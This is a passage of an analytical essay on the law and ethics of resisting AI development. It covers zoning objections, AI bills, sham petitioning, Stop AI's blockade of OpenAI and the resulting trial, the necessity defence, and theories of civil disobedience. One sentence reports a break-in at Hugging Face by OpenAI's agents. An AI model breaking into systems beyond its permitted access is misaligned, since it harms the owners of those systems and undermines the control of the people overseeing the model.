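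A zoning board has authority over land use and generally can't refuse a building because the software inside might endanger humanity. A campaigner who fears AI has to show the board some other problem, such as noise. The board has little reason to ask about her motives, since they don't affect how loud the building is. She should still be honest about what she wants. If she tells the developer that quieter fans would satisfy her when nothing would, she is getting it to spend money on a compromise she never meant to accept.

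### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made several proposals that target AI more directly, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would freeze new data-centre construction nationwide. Congress could lift the freeze only after passing comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labour protections, according to Bernard. The bill would limit future compute, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

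Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A rule about release doesn't by itself stop a company from training a model or using it internally to build the next one, so it might delay public access to frontier AI more than it delays frontier development.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a direct slowdown. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then.

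Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but these bills would still need the signature of President Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown. Congress could also make lawful delay harder. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI regulation, but the Senate removed it. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* (2026), which is highly critical of the ban's supporters, argues that the ban would have covered limits on AI data centres.

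### When petitioning becomes a sham

American law protects people who ask the government to act, even if they hope to ruin someone. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign against trucking companies, passing some of it off as the work of independent groups, and had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that none of this violated antitrust law, because the railroads were seeking government action. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to lobbying executive officials, and a later case extended it to petitions to courts and agencies.

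The doctrine has an exception for shams, in which someone uses the procedure itself as a weapon and doesn't expect to win. The Supreme Court gave an example in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991): a company files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application, simply to impose expense and delay. *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set out a two-part test for a sham lawsuit:

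1. The lawsuit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. The person who filed it was trying to harm a competitor through the process, not through the result.

A court considers why someone sued only if the lawsuit is objectively baseless. In a 1993 case, film studios had lost a lawsuit against a hotel that rented videodiscs to guests. The Supreme Court found that the studios' argument had been reasonable, so their motive didn't matter.

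Courts may judge a series of filings as a whole. In *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa County Building and Construction Trades Council* (1994), a contractor accused unions of using lawsuits and permit objections to obstruct the modernisation of a California steel plant. The appeals court found that the filings were not a sham, partly because 15 of the 29 actions had succeeded.

Campaigners against data centres seldom compete with the developer, so an antitrust claim against them is unlikely. But many courts apply the doctrine to other claims, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition. For example, federal housing officials spent eight months investigating three Berkeley residents who opposed turning a motel into housing for homeless people. In *White v. Lee* (2000), an appeals court held that the investigation violated the residents' rights, since their petitioning wasn't a sham.

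### Two objections to one data centre

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre with 40 diesel generators near a school, and its noise study assumes that the generators are off. A neighbour who thinks AI may kill everyone hires an acoustic engineer, who calculates that the monthly generator tests will exceed the county's noise limit. The board approves the project anyway. The neighbour appeals and loses after five months. Legally, her appeal wasn't a sham, even though she was also pleased about the delay, because a reasonable person could have expected to win it.

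Another neighbour appeals, claiming that he saw a rare salamander on the site. He invented the sighting, and he has read a survey that found none. He texts a friend that he will certainly lose, but that the developer's option to buy the land expires before the hearing. His appeal is baseless, and he filed it to cause delay. A judge could order him to pay costs, and the developer might sue him for abuse of process. Losing Noerr-Pennington protection wouldn't automatically make him liable, since the developer would still have to prove its claim. If he lied under oath, he could also be prosecuted.

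The second neighbour went through an official channel, but he is much closer to obstruction than to advocacy because he stopped a project the developer may have been entitled to build, without persuading anyone. A weak but truthful objection is harder to judge. Suppose a lawyer tells a third neighbour that she has a 5% chance of winning. Courts set no minimum chance of success, and she may sincerely want a ruling. Still, the smaller her chance of winning, the more likely her real aim is delay.

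### The industry's reply

Developers and their allies argue that delay can do harm even when it is legal. Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Google and Meta, said that New York's pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs". In the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026), Robert Mayo points out that a blanket ban would have stopped both of the North Dakota projects he compares. In Williston, Atlas Power built 800 feet from homes, overwhelmed the local grid and ignored complaints until the county commission voted to cut off its power. In Ellendale, Applied Digital chose a remote site, held open meetings and bought wind power that would otherwise have gone unused, which saved local customers $5 million in a year.

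This is a good objection to a blanket ban meant to protect residents, although an exemption like the one Mills wanted for Jay can partly answer it. It is much weaker against someone who wants to slow AI, because a data centre can train the same models whether or not it harms residents. That person has to deal with Mayo's other argument, that delay pushes investment towards China, Europe and the Middle East.

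Changing the rules midway can also be unfair. A developer may spend years on studies and meetings, as the one in Jay did, and then lose the project because a moratorium began a month before its final permit was due. Vested rights protect only developers who are far enough along. Some developers are now suing over local restrictions, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026 and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. The developer may well have been right, since Texas counties have little power over land use. But a small county might give in to a claim that size even if it had a good defence.

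Moratoria also help companies that already own data centres. National Law Review notes that these companies face less competition when new data centres are harder to build, and may be able to charge higher rents. One of them could lobby for a moratorium purely to keep rivals out, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect that lobbying as fully as lobbying by a family worried about their well.

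## Sit-ins and blockades in court

Stop AI's members tried to stop OpenAI themselves rather than ask a planning board or a legislature to do it, and they wanted a trial. The group's announcement of a court date for Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter listed three blockades from 2024. Members blocked the road outside an OpenAI office on 12 September, and the entrance to another office on 24 September and 21 October. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group said it planned to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. It thought that winning might leave it free to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content".

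The first member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at the city's community college for about 40 years. She lost and is probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

### The chained door

Stop AI advertised a "legal protest" outside OpenAI for the afternoon of Saturday 22 February 2025. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. Kirchner, who has since left the group, called this civil disobedience. Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door.

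OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property. The protesters turned down an offer to continue on the pavement, so officers cited them and cut the chain. Turning down the offer made Kaufmyn's case much harder to defend, because two of the four charges against her concern refusing to leave, and a defendant who pleads necessity has to show that she had no lawful alternative.

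All four charges were misdemeanours under California's Penal Code:

- *Interfering with a business* (section 602.1(a)) means intentionally obstructing or intimidating customers, or people trying to carry on business, at an establishment open to the public. The person must also refuse to leave when the owner, or a police officer acting for the owner, asks.
- *Trespass with intent to interfere* (section 602(k)) means entering land with the intention of obstructing a lawful business there. Prosecutors don't have to show that the business lost anything.
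- *Unlawful assembly* (section 407) covers two or more people who gather to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in a violent way.
- *Refusing to disperse* (section 409) means staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave. The San Francisco District Attorney described this charge as refusing to disperse "at a riot", but the offence doesn't require one.

KQED reported that Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business and were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Kaufmyn might still have disputed the charge of interfering with a business, since it's unclear whether anyone was trying to do business there on a Saturday or whether OpenAI's headquarters counts as open to the public. She would have had a much harder time denying that she meant to obstruct the company.

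The jury convicted her on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

### The dismissed charge and the sentence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Nobody else has publicly confirmed this. The District Attorney's announcement lists four convictions, but it came before the sentencing. Press reports in August still included the charge, though they may have repeated the announcement.

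The statute makes Mishaan's account plausible. Section 602.1 exempts anyone on the premises engaging in activities that the state or federal constitution protects. The other three sections have no such exemption, so a judge could dismiss the 602.1 charge and leave the rest in place.

The result is still odd, because the First Amendment generally gives people no right to protest on someone else's property, as the Supreme Court held in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976). California's constitution protects more speech on private property, and since *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979) it has let people collect signatures in large private shopping centres. But an office entrance is very different from a shopping centre, and neither constitution protects chaining a door. The judge may have worried that the jury had convicted her partly for chanting and holding signs, but this is a guess. The dismissal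 didn't establish a right to block the door, because three convictions for the same afternoon remained.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven because each day in jail counted as two. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge that order.

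The stay-away order may restrict Kaufmyn's protests more than the week in jail did. It appears to cover the pavement where the police had invited her to continue protesting in 2025, so she could now be arrested for a protest that was lawful then. Reichstadter was already under a similar order in December 2025, when police arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly violating it. He was still being held without bond the next day.

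### What the jury heard about necessity

When the trial began, Kaufmyn didn't know whether the judge would allow a necessity defence, Gazetteer SF reported. She had wanted Sam Altman to testify about the risks of AI, but the court quashed her subpoena in December.

The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley. IBTimes UK reports that he argued for rigorous safety guarantees as a condition of developing more capable AI. He said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", which doesn't quite endorse the chain. Kaufmyn said she was surprised, after his testimony, to lose on every count.

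According to IBTimes UK, she argued that her actions were necessary and the jury rejected the argument. But the press accounts don't quote the judge's instructions. He may have told jurors to acquit her if she had proved necessity, or he may only have let her explain why she did it. If he never told them they could acquit on that ground, they had no opportunity to reject the defence, and the verdict is very weak evidence of what they thought of AI.

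California's standard instruction makes the defendant prove necessity, though only as more likely than not. It includes these requirements:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm. Courts require the harm to be imminent.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. She believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed it too. An act that is unlikely to prevent the harm will fail this test.
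4. The act didn't create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
5. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

### Testing the OpenAI blockade

Kaufmyn said in late 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Courts usually look for a more immediate danger, such as a fire about to reach a house. Her best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come well before the disaster. If a ship will hit rocks in two hours but its steering will jam in ten minutes, a passenger needn't wait until the rocks are in sight to act. But she would have to show that 22 February was close to that last chance, and Reichstadter himself said that "no one knows how close that edge is".

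Stop AI also planned to rely on harms other than extinction. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn, speaking from jail, blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. These are easier to call imminent, since she says they are already happening, but it is harder to see how a locked door would prevent them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would strengthen the argument of someone who blocked the same door today, but Kaufmyn couldn't rely on it because it happened 17 months after the blockade, and the defence depends on what was reasonable when she acted.

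She had many legal alternatives, such as protesting on the pavement. After her conviction she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". This is sensible, but a prosecutor could have made the same point at her trial to show that she had a lawful option. She could reply that lawful campaigning is too slow, but judges seldom accept this because they generally treat a lawful option as adequate even when it probably won't succeed.

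The chain was very unlikely to avert anything, which is the weakest part of her case. The office was empty, and even a blockade on a working day would achieve little. Suppose it stopped a quarter of all frontier work for a full day, which is far too generous, and staff made up 90% of the loss by working from home. The formula for direct delay gives 0.25 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.025 days, or 36 minutes. Reichstadter defended the blockades by saying they had attracted attention around the world. That may be true, but attention prevents a catastrophe only if it persuades someone more powerful to act.

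Proportion is her strongest point. A court compares the harm she caused with the harm she could reasonably expect to prevent, and if AI might kill everyone, an afternoon's inconvenience at a closed office is trivial by comparison. A chained door can be dangerous in a fire, but there is no report that it trapped anyone. If the blockade would prevent nothing, though, even a small harm is too much.

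She was also not at fault for the emergency, since she had no part in building the systems she feared. An OpenAI engineer who helped train a dangerous model and then blocked its launch would have more trouble arguing this.

So the defence probably fails even if Kaufmyn is right about AI. Russell's testimony could help to show that the danger was real, but not that a padlock would reduce it.

### *Schoon* and *Ward*

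Some courts would not let protesters argue necessity to a jury. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) arose when about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood. The trial judge refused to let them plead necessity, and a federal appeals court upheld their convictions.

The court held that the necessity defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest against something else. A Black customer who sat at a segregated lunch counter was breaking the rule he opposed, so his protest was direct. The judges gave three reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted doesn't count as a harm for this purpose. A protest at a tax office can't end the policy, because only Congress can do that, and the protesters could always petition Congress.

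Kaufmyn's protest was indirect by this definition, since she wasn't protesting against trespass law. She could reply that she was trying to stop OpenAI's own work, whereas the Tucson protesters could only hope to influence Congress. But the chain didn't stop any work, which weakens that reply. *Schoon* is a federal decision, so a Californian court trying a state offence can look to it for guidance but doesn't have to follow it.

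The climate activist Ken Ward had more success. In 2016 he broke into a pipeline facility in Washington state and stopped the flow of Canadian oil. The trial judge barred his necessity defence, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), an appeals court reversed the conviction. It found that Ward had offered enough evidence on each element of the defence for a jury to consider, including evidence that years of lawful campaigning had failed. The court ruled only that he could argue necessity to a jury, not that he had proved it.

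*Ward* is a weaker precedent than it looks. In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court refused the necessity defence to a minister who stood on railway tracks used by coal and oil trains, because he had reasonable legal alternatives. Ward's action also stopped some oil, at least for a while. The nearest equivalent for AI would be shutting down a data centre during a training run, which is a much more serious offence than sitting in front of a door.

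### A bridge and a lobby

The same District Attorney prosecuted seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours in April 2024 to protest against the war in Gaza. On 2 July 2026, a jury convicted each of them of four counts of false imprisonment, one of obstructing a thoroughfare and one of unlawful assembly, according to American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’*. All were misdemeanours, but together they could lead to about five years in custody. The jury also convicted one defendant of refusing to disperse.

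The jurors deadlocked 10 to 2 in favour of guilty on felony conspiracy, the most serious charge, and 11 to 1 in favour of not guilty on trespass to interfere with a business (Mission Local, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Kaufmyn's jury had convicted her of very similar offences. The juries may have differed because a bridge is less obviously a business than OpenAI is, but jurors don't have to give reasons.

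Much of the trial was about the difference between motive and intent. The prosecutor, Angela Roze, said the protesters' motive might have been to stop a genocide, but they intended to stop traffic. A defence lawyer answered that "the message is their intent". Roze's distinction is standard in law. Kaufmyn's motive was to save humanity, but only the intent to block a door is part of the offence. A defendant who wants the jury to consider her motive usually needs a defence like necessity.

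Defence lawyers in the bridge case also presented the blockade as pressure. KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Protest Trial Opens in San Francisco* quotes one lawyer telling the jury that her client hoped for "economic consequences that people in power can't ignore". This explains the protest well, but it wouldn't help a necessity defence, because it implies that somebody else would have to end the war.

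How much a protester risks depends heavily on the prosecutor and the judge. The District Attorney charged 26 people over the bridge protest, and the courts diverted or dismissed the cases of 18 who faced only misdemeanours. After an earlier blockade of the Bay Bridge, a judge let 78 protesters pay restitution and do community service instead of standing trial, according to KQED's *Could Protesters Who Shut Down Golden Gate Bridge Be Charged*. The District Attorney opposed this.

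OpenAI faced another sit-in on 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest with QuitGPT. After two hours, police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry.

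In Washington, a person can commit unlawful entry by staying in a private building without authority after the person in charge tells her to leave. Prosecutors don't have to show that she interfered with anyone's work, and the maximum sentence is 180 days. The location suited the students' protest, since some of their signs accused OpenAI of buying senators. A necessity defence would be even harder for them than for Kaufmyn, because one organiser complained about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections, which people ordinarily try to change by lawful means.

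### British juries

Juries have acquitted some British climate protesters who had no legal defence left. In July 2022, six doctors and nurses cracked windows at the London headquarters of JP Morgan, a large funder of fossil fuels. The judge withdrew all of their defences, but the jury couldn't reach a verdict. A second jury unanimously acquitted them in February 2026, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026). A barrister from those chambers represented two of the six.

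Other defendants in the same position have been convicted. Six supporters of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25 motorway in November 2022 and stood trial for public nuisance. Judge Perrins ruled out defences of necessity, reasonable excuse and human rights. "This is a court of law, not a court of morals," he told the jury, which convicted them. In September 2025, another jury had acquitted three people over the same series of protests. The prosecution in that trial had formally agreed that climate change is an existential threat, whereas in Perrins's court it refused to agree any facts about the climate. This difference may have affected the verdicts, but the acquittal of the doctors and nurses shows that some juries acquit defendants who have no legal defence.

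Juries can do this because nobody can make them explain an acquittal. In *R v. Wang* (2005), the House of Lords held that a judge may never direct a jury to convict. American juries have the same power, though judges don't tell them about it. But in *People v. Williams* (2001), California's Supreme Court held that a judge can replace a juror who openly refuses to follow the law. A defendant who hopes for a sympathetic jury therefore relies on jurors who keep quiet about their reasons, and she can't know in advance whether she will get them.

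### What an acquittal would have settled

If the jury had acquitted Kaufmyn, the state could not have tried her again for those offences, and she wouldn't have gone to jail. But the verdict wouldn't have shown that AI threatens humanity, or even that the jurors thought so. They might have acquitted her because they doubted that anyone was trying to enter the building.

An acquittal also would not have allowed Stop AI to keep blocking doors. It would not have bound other juries, and the police could still have removed the next chain and arrested anyone sitting beside it. OpenAI could also have asked a civil court to forbid further blockades. Only a ruling from an appeals court sets a precedent, and a ruling like *Ward* gives later defendants a chance to make their argument but doesn't guarantee that they will win.

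A deadlocked jury settles even less. The doctors and nurses had to go through a second trial, and after the bridge verdicts the District Attorney said she would consider her next steps on the undecided charges. A conviction establishes that Kaufmyn broke the law, but not that OpenAI's work is safe.

### When the company sues

A company can sue protesters even after a jury has acquitted them, because it only has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. For a well-funded campaign, a lawsuit may be a bigger risk than prosecution.

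The most expensive recent example is *Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace*, which concerned protests in 2016 and 2017 against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Energy Transfer, the company behind the pipeline, accused Greenpeace of training and supplying people who trespassed and disrupted construction, and of spreading false claims about the project. Greenpeace said that it had played a small part in protests led by Native Americans and that the lawsuit was meant to silence critics. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million against three Greenpeace organisations. The judge cut this to about $345 million in October. In February 2026 he said he would order Greenpeace to pay that amount, and Greenpeace said it would seek a new trial and appeal if necessary.

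The judgment doesn't bind courts in California, but ordinary civil liability could still make a blockade costly. If a blockade keeps 500 employees from working for two hours, and each employee's time costs the company $200 an hour, the loss is $200,000. An organiser who planned the blockade and bought the chain could owe all of it, even if she stayed at home, because people who agree to commit a trespass are generally each liable for the financial loss it causes. If the office was closed, the loss might be little more than the cost of cutting the chain.

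Campaigners can also be sued for false statements. A warning that AI could kill everyone is a prediction, so it is very unlikely to be defamatory, but an accusation that a company had somebody killed is a claim of fact and can be defamatory if it is false. On its page for the February protest, Stop AI wrote that Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company, "was recently killed". The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Stop AI didn't name a killer in the quoted words, but a campaigner who named one without evidence could face a serious lawsuit.

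California gives campaigners some protection that Greenpeace lacked in North Dakota. Its law against "SLAPPs" (lawsuits aimed at public participation) lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss a weak claim over protected speech early in the case, and recover legal fees if she succeeds. It is much less useful to someone who admits to an illegal blockade, because the California Supreme Court held in *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006) that the law doesn't protect clearly illegal conduct.

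*Claiborne*, the Mississippi boycott case, also limits who has to pay damages. Stop AI's page listed 72 people as going to the "legal protest". Anyone who held a sign on the pavement and had no part in the plan to lock the door wouldn't be liable for the chain, even if they agreed with the people sitting beside it.

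## When openly breaking the law can be morally justified

Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). More than 100 people had gathered to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and police arrested four of them for blocking the entrance, according to Focal News (*Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

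A court can decide whether those four broke the law, as a jury did with Kaufmyn, but not whether they acted wrongly. Rosa Parks broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and hardly anyone now thinks she should have moved.

Most people who fear AI have not followed the four. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures. They may be timid, but they may also have good reasons to think that the danger, however great, doesn't yet justify breaking the law.

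### Four accounts

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, he defines it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. He had in mind a nearly just democracy whose citizens accept its constitution. He treats the protest as a kind of speech, in which the protester tells the majority that it is violating principles of justice it already holds.

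Rawls set three conditions for justified civil disobedience, which he called presumptions because he didn't think a theory could decide every case. The injustice should be substantial and clear, like denying a minority the vote. Ordinary appeals to the majority should have already failed. And if many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should coordinate, because respect for the law might not survive all of them acting at once.

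Martin Luther King wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in an Alabama cell after defying a judge's order against demonstrations. King (1963) argued that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty", and that such a person shows the highest respect for law. He also argued that campaigners should establish the facts, try to negotiate and prepare themselves before acting. In Birmingham, volunteers attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could take a blow without hitting back.

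Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, adapted these ideas to the climate crisis in a report for the trials of two activists. For Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report*, civil disobedience is a conscientious and communicative breach of law that aims at change through deliberation. The protester has to be sincere, and she shows it by letting others see what she does and giving her reasons. Brownlee thinks such a breach is morally justified under three conditions:

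1. *Just cause.* It responds to a substantial injustice or another morally urgent situation, such as a threat to people's survival or basic freedoms.
2. *Last resort.* The lawful alternatives are futile, either because they could never work or because the crisis will outpace them. Someone throwing one bucket of water after another at a burning house may eventually put out the fire, but by then the house will be gone.
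3. *Parsimony.* The act is no more severe than averting the threat requires, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself.

The court accepted parts of the report as evidence, but only from the pages on the history, concept and democratic role of civil disobedience. It did not adopt these conditions.

The philosopher Candice Delmas goes further than the others. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in peril, can also oblige people to resist injustice. This duty doesn't require heroism, and other considerations can outweigh it. People have some discretion over how to fulfil it, but they may not do nothing. They can often fulfil it lawfully, for instance by giving money or joining a boycott. Delmas thinks they may sometimes fulfil it through "uncivil" disobedience, which includes leaks, riots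 and other lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive. In her view, being uncivil doesn't by itself make such acts wrong, though she doesn't think all of them are right.

### Secrecy, coercion and punishment

Rawls wanted protesters to act in public and give fair notice. Brownlee thinks advance notice usually defeats the purpose, because it lets the police stop the protest before it starts. She also allows for someone who acts secretly and owns up later. *Civil Disobedience*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Delmas, gives the example of Edward Snowden, who secretly copied documents about American surveillance and then publicly explained why. An engineer who corrupts a training run and never admits it would fail all of these tests. Delmas would call the act uncivil but still ask whether it was justified.

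Rawls, Brownlee and King disagree about coercion. Rawls held that civil disobedience may warn people but "is not itself a threat", and he distinguished it from obstruction. Brownlee also rules out coercion but accepts roadblocks and sit-ins if protesters take care, for instance by letting ambulances through. King wanted to create a crisis that would force Birmingham's leaders to negotiate, and he chose the Easter shopping season so that a boycott would hurt the merchants. He later defended "constructive coercive power", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His boycott still left the merchants much more choice than chaining their doors shut would have, since they could accept the lost sales and keep their shops segregated.

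Rawls and King both expected protesters to accept punishment, which for Rawls helps to prove that they are sincere. Brownlee is less convinced, because a person may accept punishment in order to become a martyr. Accepting punishment could also mean several things: submitting to arrest, pleading guilty, offering no defence or not complaining about the sentence. Delmas thinks civil disobedience requires only submitting to arrest. Kaufmyn stayed for the police but fought the charges, and her lawyer said she would challenge part of the sentence. That satisfies Delmas but not the strictest standard, which seems too strict because a trial is a good place for a protester to explain herself, and she can hardly do that if she may not offer a defence.

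### Is the wrong clear enough?

Rawls limited civil disobedience to clear wrongs because the majority has to be able to recognise them. He thought people should not normally use it against tax policy, since judging tax policy takes speculative theories, a lot of statistics and some guesswork. The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as hard to judge.

People who want to copy the climate movement have run into this objection. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a forum post, suggested roadblocks and occupations of AI offices. A commenter replied that experts widely agree that carbon emissions are harmful but don't agree that AI threatens human extinction. The post's author cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. That median is alarming, but the answers ranged from 2% to 98%, and people who already think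 AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI risk researchers.

Philosophers had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Ronald Dworkin thought civil disobedience against them was unjustified because the two sides disagreed about policy rather than principles of justice. Robert Goodin answered that this distinction is flimsy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Protesters and governments both wanted to avoid nuclear war but disagreed about whether more missiles would make it more likely. The dispute over AI is closely parallel, since protesters and AI companies say they want to avoid catastrophe but disagree about whether it helps for a careful company to stay ahead.

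Brownlee's first condition is easier to meet, because a threat to survival counts even if nobody has violated a principle of justice. To judge whether a situation is urgent enough, she borrows three signs from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah that future generations will condemn a practice:

- People already know the arguments against it.
- Its supporters appeal to tradition, human nature or lifestyle instead of answering those arguments morally.
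- Its supporters avoid facts that might make them feel complicit.

AI development shows the first sign but not the second, since its supporters give moral arguments, including that new medicines could save lives. Evidence for the third is mixed. Some executives have reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff, but others discuss the danger more openly than most politicians do. Appiah's signs are better suited to harms that everyone can see, such as deforestation, than to a catastrophe that may never happen.

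### Have lawful means failed?

Breaking the law can be a last resort even if protesters haven't tried every lawful option. Rawls pointed out that people can always repeat a lawful appeal, so he asked only whether past attempts had shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic".

It is hard to say that about American voters in late 2026. Sixteen days before the arrests at Anthropic, they favoured new limits or requirements in nearly all the local votes on data centres. They also gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, where several bills on frontier AI were already in progress.

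The protesters have some evidence on their side. At a march on 17 September, Michaël Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington lobby in August complained that technology companies were buying elections. Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) reports a projection that the pro-AI campaign group Leading the Future would spend $200 million on the midterms. Brownlee thinks such unequal influence is a reason to give minorities some leeway to break the law. But the September marchers went on to City Hall to ask for a local AI state of emergency, so they evidently hadn't given up on government, and November's election results suggest they were right not to.

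Critics also asked King why he hadn't given Birmingham's newly elected mayor, Albert Boutwell, time to act. King had already postponed his campaign until after the run-off, and he replied that Boutwell was a segregationist too, only a gentler one, and wouldn't act without pressure. The protesters at Anthropic can't say with much confidence that the new Congress wouldn't act without pressure, because it hadn't met yet. They do know that President Trump has rejected a slowdown and could veto one. Still, the American adults outside Anthropic could generally vote, while Alabama had kept many of King's supporters from voting.

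Brownlee's idea of relative futility helps the protesters' case more, because AI is improving so quickly that even the strongest bill in Congress may well take effect too late.

But the same test applies to the blockade. Brownlee writes that it would be unconscionable to answer an emergency with an act one knows is wholly futile, and blocking an entrance delays frontier AI by minutes at most. Protesters can reply that they are trying to get the government to act sooner. But then they can't also believe that the government is beyond persuasion, and they have to believe that a blockade will persuade it faster than a lawful march would.

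### A message or a price

A blockade can be a way to send a message, to pressure a company into giving in, or both. Asking who could grant the demand helps to tell these apart. Anthropic could stop its own research, but only governments could impose the ban the protesters wanted. Blocking its door on the day of a record share offering makes more sense as a way to reach the public than as pressure on the company, since investors can buy shares without entering the building.

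It also matters when the protesters would leave. People who sit in a doorway for an hour and then go with the police have made their point. Stop AI hopes to block AI offices freely after a win in court, which sounds much more like stopping the work by force of numbers. Rawls would have called that militant action, which he thought could be justified in some circumstances, but not by his account of civil disobedience.

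A shorter protest is also easier to justify under Brownlee's parsimony condition. She is wary of breaching court orders because this seems to challenge the court itself. Going back to OpenAI's door in defiance of a stay-away order would therefore be harder to justify than sitting there the first time. However, King was in jail for breaching a court order, and Brownlee allows that persistence in a just cause can count in a protester's favour. The condition is stricter for people who have easier ways to be effective. A famous AI researcher who can get a meeting with a senator has less excuse for a blockade than a student who can't.

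The more symbolic a blockade is, the better it fits Rawls's account, but the harder it is to defend in court as necessary, because that defence requires a reasonable belief that the act was needed to prevent the harm. Protesters who plan to plead necessity would find it difficult to argue that the blockade was needed to save humanity while describing it outside court as a form of speech.

### The case for disobedience

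Suppose a company stores explosives under a town, and experts disagree about whether the chance of an explosion is 1% or 20%. The residents can object that nobody asked them, even if they don't know which estimate is right. AI developers may be putting everyone in a similar position, and most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections. King thought a law was unjust if the people it bound had been denied any vote on it. Neither a farmer in Kenya nor a child in San Francisco has a say in what American law lets OpenAI build.

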